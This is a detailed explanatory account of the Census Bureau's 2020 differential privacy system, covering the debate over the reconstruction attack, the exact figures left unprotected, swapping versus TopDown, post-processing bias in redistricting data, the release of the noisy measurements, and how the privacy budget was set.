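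Overall, 91.8 per cent of reconstructed records agreed with the confidential file. Agreement was 74 per cent in blocks of one to nine people, where the Bureau had concentrated its swapping, and between 90 and 93 per cent in all larger blocks. The table shows the results of the second step. A match was correct if it identified the right person and gave that person's actual race and ethnicity. "Residents who stood out" were the only people of their sex and age on the block, and their race or ethnicity differed from the most common one there.

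| People the attacker looked for | Source of the names | Found a match | Matches that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Commercial databases | 60% | 41% |
| Everyone | The confidential census file | 97% | 78% |
| Residents who stood out | Commercial databases | 14% | 89% |
| Residents who stood out | The confidential census file | 86% | 82% |

The rows that use the confidential file represent a worst case, in which an attacker's outside information is as good as the Bureau's own. Jessica Hullman's blog post *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021) gives the worst-case figure at the time as about 180 million confirmed re-identifications, or 58 per cent of the population. John Abowd, the Bureau's chief scientist, called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming".

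Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, disputed them. They simulated a random reconstruction and argued that chance explains much of the matching. For example, if every age from 0 to 79 is equally common, someone who guesses a sex and an age at random will match at least one resident of a 100-person block 47 per cent of the time. Race is often easy to guess as well, because many blocks are nearly uniform. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* predicts that everyone on a block has the majority's race and ethnicity. It calls this procedure a "simple inference non-attack", on the grounds that the Bureau intends its users to be able to make that inference.

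Random guesses about sex and age succeed much less often in small blocks, and only 5 per cent of the time in a block of nine. In *Response to Hullman's Blog Post*, Ruggles says Hullman's main substantive point was that the reconstruction beats chance in blocks with fewer than ten residents. The Bureau reports a 74 per cent match rate for those blocks, but it accepts adult ages within a band of several years. This makes lucky matches more likely, but not nearly enough to explain the result.

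The Bureau's reply relies on residents whose race differed from the most common one on their block. Guessing the block's most common race is always wrong for these residents, yet the attack was right in 89 per cent of matches. The comparison makes the attack look better because the Bureau chose a group for which the rival method is bound to fail. Even so, luck cannot explain this accuracy. The information must have come from the detailed tables, and so in large part from these residents' own answers.

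Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued separately that a practically infinite number of different lists fit the same tables, and that each list attaches identities to different records, so one list proves nothing. Abowd and colleagues can answer this objection for the 70 per cent of blocks, home to 97 million people, where an attacker can verify from the published tables alone that the reconstruction is perfect. Within those blocks, the attack inferred the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million residents who differed from the majority, and was right 95 per cent of the time. Muralidhar's objection still partly holds for the other 212 million Americans.

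*A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2025) adds the reservation that a real attacker does not have the confidential file, and so could not check how accurate the inferences were or tell which people were vulnerable. This makes the attack less useful to a criminal, but it doesn't make the inferences less correct, and their correctness may be enough to meet the wording "can be identified".

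The Bureau therefore has a good case for the 3.4 million, about 1 per cent of the population, and a much weaker one for the 58 per cent. A later test, reported by Abowd and Hawes, supports this. It applied the same attack to 2010 data that the Bureau had protected with the 2020 method. Among residents who stood out, the share of matches that were right fell from 81 to 24 per cent. But 27 per cent of all residents still counted as confirmed re-identifications. If each of those were a breach, the 2020 method would have failed too. Many must be inferences from group statistics, so the critics were right that the headline measure mixed these with real disclosures.

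### Figures with no noise at all

The second gap concerns the invariants. For the 2020 census the Bureau published three kinds of figure exactly as counted:

- the population of each state, because the Constitution requires the actual count for dividing up seats in the House (the noise therefore could not change any state's seats, although critics later claimed that it had)
- the number of housing units on each block
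- the number of occupied group quarters of each type on each block, group quarters being places such as prisons, nursing homes and student residences

Bailie and colleagues attribute the last two to operational needs and data quality. Both also describe buildings, which anyone can count from the street, and the Bureau did add noise to the number of people in those buildings.

An exact figure breaks the definition of differential privacy, and the inequality from the start of this account shows why. Suppose the Bureau publishes the count for the block of ten without noise, and let *E* be the event that the published count is 4. Its probability is 1 if the tenth resident said yes and 0 if not, so the inequality becomes

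$$1 \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \times 0 + \delta$$

If differential privacy has to hold for every pair of files that differ in one record, a procedure that publishes even one exact total about people has an infinite ε. No finite ε satisfies the definition unless δ is 1, which gives no protection.

Comparing fewer files avoids this problem. If the state's population is public, everyone can rule out a file that implies a different population, so the proof can leave it out. The guarantee then covers only pairs of files that agree on all the invariants.

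Suppose an attacker has a complete list of a state's residents except for those in one house. The list contains 1,000,000 people, and the Bureau publishes the state's exact population, 1,000,003. The attacker now knows for certain that three people live in the house. The Bureau's ρ of 2.63 does not limit this inference, because the proof covers only comparisons between files with the same state total, and a file with two or four people in the house would have a different total. The guarantee still covers the three residents' ages and races, since those can vary without changing the total.

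The proof has a similar gap concerning which state a person lives in. Moving Jessie's record from Ohio to Indiana changes both states' totals, so the proof does not cover that change. It does cover Jessie swapping places with someone in Indiana, but the swap alters two records, which makes the limit on ρ four times as high, about 10.5.

Nobody has a list like the attacker's. If the attacker's figure for the rest of the state could easily be wrong by 1,000 people, knowing the exact state total would typically change the odds between three residents and two by about a tenth of one per cent. This is a good reason not to worry about state totals, but it depends on what attackers don't know, and differential privacy had appealed to the Bureau partly because it avoided relying on such arguments.

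### The guarantee with its exceptions written in

Bailie and colleagues make the exceptions part of the definition. They group all possible census files into "universes", with two files in the same universe if they agree on every invariant. The inequality has to hold only for pairs within a universe. Publishing the invariants uses none of the budget, because they are the same throughout a universe, but publishing anything further always uses some.

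The inequality has to hold in every universe, including those that did not come about. Bailie, Gong and Meng (2026) give the example of a national count of 330 million in *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics*. A method that protected people only if the count came to exactly that number would be useless, since the Bureau has to design its system before it knows the count. They also observe that differential privacy has had an invariant from the beginning. The original definition compared files with the same number of records, so an agency could always publish that number exactly.

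On their account, a complete guarantee has five parts. An agency has to state which files are possible, which of them the proof compares, what counts as a single change (such as one person's record or one household's), how it measures the difference between two sets of results, and how large a difference it allows. The privacy-loss parameter specifies only the last part.

Bailie and colleagues prove that the Bureau's figure of ρ = 2.63 for the TopDown Algorithm's redistricting data is correct when the guarantee includes the three invariants. They also prove that no finite ρ is large enough if any one of the three is left out. With the main demographic and housing file included, ρ rises to 15.29. For all the principal 2020 files together, it is 55.37, or an ε of about 127 by the simple conversion formula. Even that total omits some publications that drew on the confidential data, including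 the Bureau's own measures of the system's accuracy.

The proof also protects each record in the edited file separately, and a person may account for more than one. Where answers were missing, the Bureau filled the gaps by copying other people's records, and people have no way to find out whether theirs were copied. If the Bureau copied someone's record once, she is in the file twice, and her overall ρ is about 221 instead of 55.

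The proof also assumes perfectly random noise. Garfinkel and Leclerc estimated that the 2020 census would need about 90 terabytes of random data, and the Bureau planned to produce it with a cryptographic generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long stream. The output looks random to any attacker with realistic computing power, but an attacker with unlimited power could in principle distinguish it from truly random data. The usual claim that differential privacy holds against unlimited computing power therefore doesn't strictly apply to a system that uses such a generator, even though the mathematics is correct.

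### Swapping by the same rules

Once a guarantee may have exceptions, swapping can have one too. Bailie and colleagues prove this for a version they call the Permutation Swapping Algorithm. It sorts households into groups, for example all the two-person households in a county. It selects each household with probability *p*, then shuffles the locations of the selected households within each group so that none keeps its own. If the largest group contains *b* households, the method satisfies pure differential privacy, subject to its invariants, with

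$$\varepsilon = \ln(b+1) - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

for all but extremely high values of *p*. To imitate the 2010 census, they put the largest group at 3.65 million households and the swap rate at 2 to 4 per cent, a range that outside researchers have reported. The result is an ε between 18.3 and 19. This is only a rough guide to the real 2010 system, which did not select households with equal probability.

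A reader who knew only the privacy figures might conclude that the Bureau had abandoned the better system. The figure for swapping, the old method, is 19, compared with 127 for the 2020 files. The swapping figure also covers every table made from the swapped file, and it applies to whole households, while the 2020 figure applies to individual people.

That conclusion would be wrong, or at least unfounded, because swapping leaves far more figures exact. In 2010 these invariants included the numbers of adults and children on every block, and every characteristic of people and households for some larger area that the Bureau has not named. Bailie and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the Bureau had applied their algorithm to the 2020 data in various ways.

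| Households change places between | But stay within the same | Size of largest group | ε at a 5% swap rate | ε at a 50% swap rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counties | State | 13.5 million | 19.4 | 16.4 |
| Tracts | County | 3.4 million | 18.0 | 15.1 |
| Blocks | Block group | 6,204 | 11.7 | 8.7 |

At the 50 per cent rate in the first row, the Bureau scatters half of a state's households among its counties. At the 5 per cent rate in the last row, it moves one household in twenty a short distance and publishes exact figures for every block group, yet ε is much lower. Exact figures don't count towards ε, so publishing more of them leaves less for the method to protect and gives it a better (lower) ε. An agency could even declare every figure in the file invariant, publish the whole file and truthfully report an ε of zero.

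So ε cannot rank two systems whose invariants differ. If one system has all of the other's invariants and more, its guarantee is weaker, other things being equal, though the theory does not show by how much. But swapping and TopDown each have invariants that the other lacks. Swapping fixes the number of 25-to-34-year-olds in the country, which TopDown does not, while TopDown fixes the number of nursing homes on each block, which swapping may not.

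Bailie and colleagues suggest comparing such systems by how well they withstand an actual attack. The Bureau did this when it tested a stronger form of swapping on the 2010 data. Among residents who stood out, 33 per cent of the attacker's matches were right under the stronger swapping and 24 per cent under the new method. Abowd and Hawes add that the number of children in a county was off by 256 on average under the swapping and by 10 under the new method. These results are decent evidence for the Bureau's choice, and they make no use of ε. They also depend on simulated attacks of the kind that Ruggles and Muralidhar had disputed, and a formal guarantee was supposed to make such attacks less necessary.

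### Which exceptions matter

Garfinkel and Leclerc concede that the 2020 system is not "end-to-end differentially private" and that the invariants weaken its guarantee, but they still call that guarantee "precise and provable". A strict reader of the original definition would say that neither TopDown nor swapping is differentially private. That reader is right about the facts the invariants reveal, because no choice of ρ protects them.

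Garfinkel and Leclerc have the stronger argument about 2020, because the exceptions are few enough to list in a sentence, and citizens can read them and decide whether they object. The same defence would be much less convincing for the swapping used in 2010. The two theorems have the same form and differ only in their lists of exceptions, but the 2010 list includes the exact number of adults and children on every block, which is much of what an attacker would want to start from.

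Of the three invariants in 2020, the state totals matter least, for the reason already given. The counts of group quarters reveal little that the neighbours don't know, except perhaps that a small facility was occupied at the time of the census. The counts of housing units are the most sensitive, because some blocks have only one or two. A building inspector who sees a single house on a block where the Bureau reports two housing units can infer a second dwelling, possibly one without a permit. On a block with one housing unit and no group quarters, every statistic describes one household. The noise still protects the residents' answers, but an attacker knows which household the statistics describe.

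It is less clear how much the three help an attacker in practice. Bailie and colleagues cite work showing that reconstruction attacks succeed more often as an agency adds invariants, but they leave the size of the effect at census scale to future research.

The largest decision about invariants was probably to drop two of them, the exact population of each block and its exact number of adults. The Bureau had kept block populations exact in 2010 and considered doing so again in 2020. Abowd and Hawes explain that if an attacker knows a block has exactly seven residents, every reconstruction that fits the tables puts seven records there, and each has the right block. If the published figure is only close to seven, different reconstructions can put records in different blocks, and over 5.9 million blocks the number of possible reconstructions becomes astronomically large. Much of the protection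 against reconstruction comes from that uncertainty. But the change also meant that the people who draw voting districts no longer had exact populations for the blocks they build them from.

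## What processing after the noise did to accuracy

The TopDown Algorithm removed negative counts and made the remaining counts add up to their totals before map-drawers received any block populations in 2021. There is a short proof that this post-processing could not weaken the privacy guarantee.

Suppose a procedure *M* satisfies differential privacy with some ε and δ, and let *f* be any computation that takes the results of *M* and nothing else from the confidential file. Then running *M* and *f* in turn satisfies differential privacy with the same ε and δ. To prove it, take any set *S* of final results, and let *f*⁻¹(*S*) be all the noisy results that *f* would turn into a member of *S*. For two files *x* and *x′* that differ in one record,

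$$P(f(M(x)) \in S) = P(M(x) \in f^{-1}(S)) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(M(x') \in f^{-1}(S)) + \delta = e^{\varepsilon} P(f(M(x')) \in S) + \delta$$

The two equalities hold because the output of *f* is in *S* exactly when the noisy results are in *f*⁻¹(*S*). The inequality between them is the original guarantee, which holds for every set of noisy results and therefore for *f*⁻¹(*S*). If *f* makes random choices of its own, the inequality holds for each possible choice and therefore for the average over them. A similar theorem holds for ρ.

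The second step of the TopDown Algorithm used some confidential information, because it made the results match the invariants. The theorem's condition on *f* therefore holds for that step only if the guarantee treats the invariants as public, as the Bureau's did.

The proof doesn't refer to the true counts, so it can't show whether *f* moves the results closer to them or further away. The theorem would hold for a program that replaced every count in the country with 7, and also for one that halved the variance of the error by averaging two independent noisy measurements of the same county.

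### Fitting the noise to an old product

The simplest method would have been to add noise to each table and publish the result. *Issues Encountered Deploying Differential Privacy* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Powazek, 2018) explains that the Bureau rejected this because the noise would have made the tables nearly useless at any sensible ε, and the tables would have contradicted one another.

The Bureau's tabulation software also couldn't use the noisy counts as they were. It makes each table by counting a list of individual records, and such a list can't contain −1 children or 2.4 adults.

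Many users expected the same kind of data. Researchers had worked with individual records since the Bureau released a file of them from the 1960 census. Federal courts require congressional districts within a state to be as nearly equal in population as practicable. Map-drawers often balance districts to within one person, and they would have had little use for blocks with negative populations.

The Bureau's own editing rules imposed further limits. A six-year-old can't have a 30-year-old child, so that count has to stay zero after noise is added. Garfinkel and colleagues call this a structural zero. A sampling zero is a count that just happens to be zero, such as the number of women over 65 in a particular nursing home, and the noise may add two. Staff couldn't always tell the two kinds apart. A men's prison may have no female residents because the rules forbid it or because none live there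 at the moment, and the Bureau could no longer check the confidential data to find out which.

OnTheMap, the Bureau's earlier project, had done little to prepare it for this. The Bureau had designed OnTheMap as a new product with modern privacy protection, whereas the first US census dates from 1790 and its users had long-established habits. The Bureau did try to change some tables. A table of children in households headed by a Hispanic person needs much more noise than a table of Hispanic children, because changing one record can move every child in a large household from one row to another. But the Bureau still released a set of ordinary-looking census tables, which it produced by post-processing.

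### How removing negative counts moves people

Take a table cell that is truly empty, and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noisy value averages zero, since it is as likely to be −3 as +3. If the Bureau then replaces every negative value with zero, the positive errors stay and the negative ones disappear. The average becomes

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.8$$

so an empty cell gains about 0.8 people. The gain is smaller for cells that have people in them, because the noise less often takes them below zero.

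| True count | Average gain from replacing negatives with zero |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.06 |
| 5 | less than 0.01 |

This cut-off makes each cell more accurate. The true count can't be negative, so changing −3 to zero always moves the figure closer to the truth. For an empty cell, the typical error falls from 2 to 1.4. But the cut-off can make totals less accurate. Across 1,000 empty cells, the original errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 63 in the total. After the cut-off, the total is about 800 too high.

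Now suppose these cells belong to a town of 10,000 people, all in 100 other cells of 100 people each. If the Bureau has a reliable total for the town, it can't publish cells that add up to 10,800. It could scale every cell down until the total was right. Each populated cell would then lose about 7 people, and together they would lose about 740 to cells where nobody lives.

A better method imposes both conditions at once by finding the non-negative numbers that add up to 10,000 and have the smallest sum of squared differences from the noisy ones. TopDown used a more elaborate version. In the town, the method subtracts about 1.9 from every noisy cell and sets any negative result to zero. More than four-fifths of the empty cells then correctly end up at zero, and the number of people moved falls from 740 to about 190. The method still systematically moves people from populated cells to empty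 ones, with each populated cell losing about 1.9 people on average and each empty cell gaining about 0.19.

A neighbourhood's composition therefore affects its total. Suppose each neighbourhood in the town has 11 cells. If all the residents of a neighbourhood belong to one category, it has one populated cell and ten empty ones, so its losses and gains cancel. If they are spread over five categories, the neighbourhood loses about 8 people. An uninhabited neighbourhood gains 2. Most cells in the real redistricting data were empty and so could gain people.

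Studies by the Bureau and by outside researchers found the same tendency in the real system. *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy* (Gong, 2020) reports that post-processing tended to raise small counts and lower large ones, often by more than the privacy noise alone had changed them. Gong compares this with regression towards the mean, because fitting many noisy numbers to a common set of constraints pulls the extreme ones towards the middle.

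### What happened to voting districts

Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of Differential Privacy for Census Data and Its Impact on Redistricting*, looked for such effects in the Bureau's test files of April 2021. The Bureau made these files by applying the new system to the 2010 census, once with ε at 12.2 and once with ε at 4.5. Kenny and colleagues compared the files with the published 2010 figures and simulated large numbers of district maps to see how the changes would affect redistricting.

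In the protected data, precincts with a mixture of races, or of Democrats and Republicans, systematically lost population compared with more uniform ones. The invented town would lead us to expect this, although TopDown had many more constraints and its effects were harder to predict. Kenny and colleagues also concluded that districts drawn from the protected data would probably violate the "one person, one vote" rule as courts currently interpret it, because districts with equal populations in the protected data were less equal in the original count.

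The comparison was sound for total populations, because swapping had left them exact in 2010. It was less reliable for race, because swapping had changed the race data by an unknown amount.

The Bureau's most substantial reply was to raise ε from 6 to 19.61 over six rounds of test files. Gong credits the increase with letting the Bureau meet the accuracy targets users had asked for, though with considerably weaker privacy protection. The 2021 study therefore describes a noisier system than the one that produced the final data. It is good evidence that post-processing can favour some kinds of places over others, but weaker evidence of how much it did so in the published 2020 figures.

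*Census TopDown* (Cohen, Duchin and colleagues, 2021) reached a more reassuring conclusion on similar questions, using reconstructed data for Texas. It found that map-drawers could still produce districts with tolerable population balance, and that analysts could still detect racially polarised voting, which courts look for in Voting Rights Act cases. The disagreement is partly about how equal district populations must be. A deviation of a few dozen people in a district of 700,000 is trivial if the aim is fair representation, but it matters if a court expects equality to the last person.

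Single blocks were a harder problem. The Bureau processed people and housing units separately, so a block could have residents but no occupied homes, or occupied homes but no residents. Some blocks had children but no adults. The nine fake people in the title of the Full Stack Economics article were supposed to live in one house. The Bureau advised users to combine blocks into larger areas before drawing conclusions. This works for most statistics because random errors partly cancel, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the blocks in an area share. Combining blocks also did little for the Bureau's reputation, because anyone can see that a house with four toddlers and no adults is wrong, and swapping had rarely produced such obvious errors.

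A later study, *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2024), reached a more favorable conclusion about post-processing. The team had two independent runs of TopDown on the 2010 census and the noisy measurements from one of them. Because those measurements have no systematic error and a known spread, the team could use them to estimate the errors from both TopDown and swapping.

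"Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods" reports that the noisy measurements contained too much error to use without a statistical model of that error, especially for Hispanic and multiracial populations. Post-processing removed much of the noise and produced figures about as accurate as those from swapping. The errors under both methods were generally no larger than other errors in the census, though they could be relatively large in places with few people.

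Post-processing introduced biases, as critics said, but it also made most figures more accurate. A user who wanted a plausible number for a single small town was probably better off with the processed figure than with the raw noisy one.

### Three errors in one figure

When a published count looks wrong, three different things may have gone wrong with it:

$$\text{published} - \text{true} = (\text{published} - \text{noisy}) + (\text{noisy} - \text{counted}) + (\text{counted} - \text{true})$$

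The first bracket is the change made by post-processing, the second is the privacy noise, and the third is the error in the census count itself.

The third can be by far the largest. After the 2020 census, the Bureau interviewed a separate sample of households to estimate whom it had missed or counted twice. It estimated that the census had, on balance, missed about 5 per cent of Hispanic residents and overcounted non-Hispanic White residents by about 1.6 per cent. At the national rate, the census would have missed about 1,000 Hispanic residents in a county with 20,000. The privacy noise in a county's total population had a standard deviation of about 2 people.

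This comparison helped the Bureau's case, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If the census already missed 1,000 people in a county, its officials can still object to the Bureau deliberately adding a second error. For a single block, the added error may also be larger than the counting error. Enumerators may have counted a street of 20 people perfectly, and the published figure may still be wrong by several people.

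The Bureau published the exact distribution of the noise, but it can only estimate the counting error, and the estimates are poor for small places. Anyone who has the noisy measurements can calculate the change made by post-processing by subtracting them from the published counts, but that change isn't independent of the noise. If noise changes an empty cell's count to −3 and post-processing sets it back to zero, the two errors cancel exactly. Adding up their sizes would therefore exaggerate the total error.

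### Why Gong wanted the noise without the processing

A statistician can deal with even a large error if its distribution is known. Gong shows this with a simple regression on hypothetical regions, where a quantity *y* rises by 4, on average, for every extra unit of a count *x*. The true values of *x* have a variance of 10. An agency protects both quantities at ε = 0.25 by adding noise with a variance of 32, drawn from a Laplace distribution, the continuous version of the two-sided geometric noise described earlier.

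An analyst who ignores the noise will get the slope wrong, because much of the variation in the published *x* has nothing to do with *y*. In a large sample, the estimated slope shrinks by the factor

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x)}{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})} = \frac{10}{10+32} \approx 0.24$$

so a slope of 4 appears as about 0.95. Collecting more regions doesn't help. In Gong's simulation with ten regions, the usual 95 per cent confidence regions rarely contained the true values. With ε raised to 1, the noise variance falls to 2 and the estimated slope would be about 3.3.

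But if the agency has published the noise distribution, the analyst can correct the bias. The published *x* has a variance of 42, and the noise accounts for 32 of it, so the true variance must be 10. Dividing the estimated slope of 0.95 by 10/42 gives back the true slope of 4. The corrected estimate is still less certain than one from the confidential data.

Gong extends the method to almost any statistical model. Let *s* be the confidential counts, *s̃* the published ones, and β the quantity the analyst wants to know. If *L*(β; *s*) measures how well a value of β fits the confidential counts, then its fit to the published ones is

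$$L^{*}(\beta;\tilde s) = \int p(\tilde s \mid s)\, L(\beta; s)\, ds$$

The analyst considers every possible set of true counts and weights each by *p*(*s̃* | *s*), the probability that the privacy method would have turned it into the published data. Gong proves that an analyst must know this probability exactly to get the right answer to every question under every model. With swapping, analysts could not know it because the Bureau kept the swap rate secret.

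Analysts can calculate the probability of an error of any given size in TopDown's noisy counts before post-processing. In practice, they can't do this for the processed figures, even though the Bureau published the code. After post-processing, the error in one block's count depends on the noise in its neighbours, its county and its state, and on how many true counts nearby are close to zero. The resulting probability has no formula, and an ordinary computer can't simulate it. Gong uses the term procedural transparency for this situation, in which everyone can read how the Bureau made the figures but hardly anyone can calculate what that implies for a particular regression.

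Even without later processing, noise can mislead an analyst who doesn't correct for it. The index of dissimilarity, a common measure of segregation, runs from 0 when two groups are spread identically over a county's tracts to 1 when they are completely separate. Suppose a county has ten tracts, each with 1,000 White and 10 Black residents, so the true index is 0. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each tract's counts raises the index to about 0.08 on average, because the index adds up absolute differences between tracts, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. An analyst who knows the noise distribution can correct for this, but only by building the noise into the model.

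### The argument over releasing the noisy measurements

On August 12, 2021, the day the Bureau published the redistricting data, a group of privacy researchers wrote to its acting director, Ron Jarmin, to ask for the noisy measurements as well. The group included Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy. They relied on the same theorem that had allowed the Bureau to post-process. The Bureau had calculated its privacy loss for the noisy measurements, before any processing, so the published ρ already covered their release. Withholding them added no guaranteed protection and prevented researchers from measuring the biases that post-processing had introduced.

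JASON, the scientific advisory group, recommended releasing the files, provided that they did not unduly increase the risk of disclosure. The files would amount to a second set of official numbers, some of them negative, that disagreed with the first. JASON considered this drawback but thought the Bureau should not make its data less informative merely because some people might misunderstand or misuse it.

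Justin Phillips, a political scientist at Columbia University, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the measurements from the 2010 test data. The Bureau released those in April 2023. It released the noisy measurements for the 2020 redistricting data that June, almost two years after the letter.

Specialists could now do what Gong had proposed, and the 2024 comparison of TopDown with swapping was one result. Ordinary users gained much less. In *Making Differential Privacy Work for Census Data Users*, McCartan, Simko and Imai (2023) found the files hard to open and work with, and had to convert them to a usable format themselves. *Incompatibilities Between Current Practices in Statistical Data Analysis and Differential Privacy* (2023) points out that most analysts have neither the training nor the computing power to make the corrections. Gong concedes that the calculation can be very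 demanding even when the noise is known exactly.

The noisy file was little use on its own to a planner in a small town, because the typical error in its direct measurement of a block's total population was larger than the population of most blocks. Combining that measurement with the others could give a sensible estimate with a margin of error, but this required software that the Bureau had not supplied with the census tables. Some users decided they would rather have swapping back, which had not made their analyses any more valid but which they had never had to think about.

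### How much published research survives

Four months after the Department of Commerce banned random noise, Ryan Steed, Alessandro Acquisti and Eduardo Abraham Schnadower Mustri published *Reproducibility of Social Science Research Using Aggregate Statistics with Noise Infused for Differential Privacy* (2026). They checked whether 303 findings from 93 published social science papers held when noise was added to the statistics. According to MIT Sloan's *New research finds privacy protections preserve most social science findings*, about 91 per cent of the conclusions held under commonly used privacy settings (roughly 27 changed), and 77 per cent held under much stronger protection (roughly 70 changed).

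The researchers also found that the effects of the noise were generally smaller than the differences between many social science studies and their replications, and often mattered less than ordinary measurement error.

These results are evidence against the claim that noise makes data worthless for research. They are less informative about the 2020 census, because the amount of noise varied greatly between types of count, and post-processing then changed the errors in ways that depended on neighbouring counts. A finding that holds under independent noise of a known size might not hold under a bias that undercounts mixed neighbourhoods and overcounts uniform ones, especially if the finding is about segregation.

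A published finding also usually rests on a pattern across many places, so an error in one makes little difference. A town of 300 people applying for a grant has only its own figure, and an opposite error elsewhere doesn't help it.

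## Who decides how much accuracy to trade for privacy

The Bureau could have published a more accurate count for a town of 300 people by raising the total privacy-loss budget, which would have weakened the protection of everybody's record, or by taking part of the budget from other counts, which would have made those noisier. Its staff could calculate how much budget the town's count needed, but not whether the town's grant application justified weaker privacy or noisier counts elsewhere.

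John Abowd, the Bureau's chief scientist, describes the possible settings as a curve relating privacy loss to accuracy. In Oliver Wyman Forum's *How the US Census Is Balancing Data Needs and Privacy*, an interview from April 2020, he warns that a system can easily end up inside the curve, where it gives up more privacy or accuracy than it has to. Engineers can fix that with a better algorithm. Once they have, any further gain in accuracy means giving up some privacy, and somebody has to pick a point on the curve. Abowd calls this "a social choice", and he told his engineers to leave it to the Bureau's senior executives.

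### Putting a price on both

In *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, Abowd and Schmutte (2018) apply a standard approach from economics. They propose that an agency add privacy protection until the benefit of a little more no longer exceeds the harm from the lost accuracy. Accuracy and privacy are both public goods here, because everybody gets the same published tables and the same ρ covers everybody's record, so the agency has to add up what each person would give for more of either.

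A simplified version shows what this requires. Suppose the Bureau has already fixed each count's share of the budget and only has to choose the total, ρ. The variance of the noise in every count is then proportional to 1/ρ. Let *A* be the harm, in dollars, that the noise would do to all data users together at ρ = 1, and let *B* be the harm to everyone's privacy from each unit of ρ. If both harms grow in proportion, the total is

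$$C(\rho) = \frac{A}{\rho} + B\rho$$

and it is smallest where the two marginal harms are equal, at

$$\rho^{*} = \sqrt{A/B}$$

The Bureau's ρ of 2.63 is the best choice if *A*, the harm noise would do at ρ = 1, is about 6.9 times *B*, the value of lowering ρ by one. Suppose each of 331 million people would pay ten cents to lower ρ by one. *B* is then 33 million dollars, and 2.63 is best if *A* is 229 million dollars. If people would pay a dollar each and *A* stays the same, the best ρ falls to 0.83, and the noise in every count should be 78 per cent larger.

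These sums are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. Abowd and Schmutte say that progress depends on better evidence of what people would pay for privacy and for accuracy. Researchers could hardly ask this directly in a survey, since respondents would have to know what a unit of ρ does, and even specialists misread the published ε. General questions about privacy are easier to answer, but the answers don't show how much people would pay for it.

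It is also unclear whose preferences should count, and how much. Adding up willingness to pay gives more weight to people with more money. Counting everyone equally avoids that, but it lets a small loss to many people outweigh a large loss to a few. Some American Indian reservations have fewer than 100 residents. An error of 20 people could matter a great deal there but would barely change a national total. Garfinkel and colleagues called this an equity issue in 2018 and noted that differential privacy had no well-developed theory for handling it.

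A deeper objection is that confidentiality may not be something to trade for accuracy at all. The census law forbids certain disclosures whether or not the public would gain from them. The Bureau's staff swear a lifelong oath to keep answers confidential, and they have historical reasons to take it seriously. boyd and Sarathy (2026) recount in *Differential Perspectives* that officials used census data to help intern Americans of Japanese ancestry during the Second World War, after Congress had overridden the law that protected the data. Few people could have sensibly estimated the value of that protection ten years earlier.

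The same history also shows that ε covers only a narrow set of privacy risks. After the 2000 census, the Bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security special tabulations of Arab Americans. These were statistics about a group, which differential privacy permits at any ε, so a lower ε would have protected individual records without preventing that use.

So the economic approach identifies the judgements an agency still has to make. Garfinkel and colleagues found the literature on how policymakers should set ε "very sparse".

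### The committee and the people it consulted

The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, a group of the Bureau's senior executives, decided how much accuracy to trade for privacy. By 2018 it had set ε for one data product. Staff prepared graphs of accuracy against privacy loss, and the committee picked a value that gave enough accuracy. It then tripled that value so that the researchers could publish more from the same data without asking again. As a result, two-thirds of the privacy-loss budget was for statistics the committee had not yet considered. Garfinkel and colleagues add that the final value was far higher than the inventors of differential privacy had envisaged, since their writings imply values much less than one.

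The Census Bureau first wanted to find out which statistics people needed, so in July 2018 it published a notice asking how they used the 2010 tables. Bouk and boyd, in *Democracy's Data Infrastructure*, point out that the Bureau did not tell users in the notice that their answers would help to redesign how it produced its data. The National Academies panel found only a cryptic warning there that the Bureau might publish less detail. Abowd announced the new approach on a government blog a month after the notice. People who didn't know they were competing for a limited privacy budget had no reason to rank their needs, and according to boyd and Sarathy, users replied that they needed all of the data.

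The Bureau next published the program code, expecting it to inform and empower users, but most of them wanted to see what the system would do to figures they knew. In October 2019 the Bureau released the first test files made from the 2010 responses, which it called demonstration data. That December, users presented their comparisons at the National Academies workshop.

The workshop exposed a problem that the Bureau had not fully recognised. Many real communities cut across TopDown's hierarchy of states, counties, tracts and blocks. About 40 per cent of incorporated places cross tract boundaries, and almost 40 per cent of American Indian reservations cross county boundaries. Errors were much larger for such places. The American Statistical Association's *Assessing the Use of Differential Privacy for the 2020 Census* explains that the Bureau had given them no direct share of the privacy-loss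 budget. Many participants concluded that the Bureau would need to increase that budget or publish fewer tables.

The Bureau's scientific advisers also found the choice hard. Abowd summed up their reaction to the test results as "Oh my God, this is incredibly hard, and we don't agree."

Over the next year and a half the Bureau consulted federal agencies, states, tribal leaders, demographers and civil rights groups, and changed the system in response. It created a separate branch of the hierarchy in each state for American Indian and Alaska Native areas. For redistricting, it adopted an accuracy target. In any area of more than 500 people, the share of the largest demographic group had to be within five percentage points of the collected value 95 per cent of the time.

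The Bureau also refused some requests. The National Congress of American Indians asked it to publish exact state-level data for tribal areas, and *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens* (Abdu, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) reports that it declined. State demographers asked it to put at least one person in every occupied home, which would have removed some of the strangest results. This change would have added constraints to a system that already had trouble meeting the existing ones, and the Bureau did not make it.

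### How the budget rose

| Date | Data | Total ε |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | First demonstration data | 6 |
| April 2021 | Redistricting demonstration data | 12.2 |
| June 2021 | Redistricting data, final setting | 19.61 |
| March 2022 | Redistricting and main demographic and housing data, demonstration | 40 |
| May 2023 | Redistricting and main demographic and housing data, as published | 53 |

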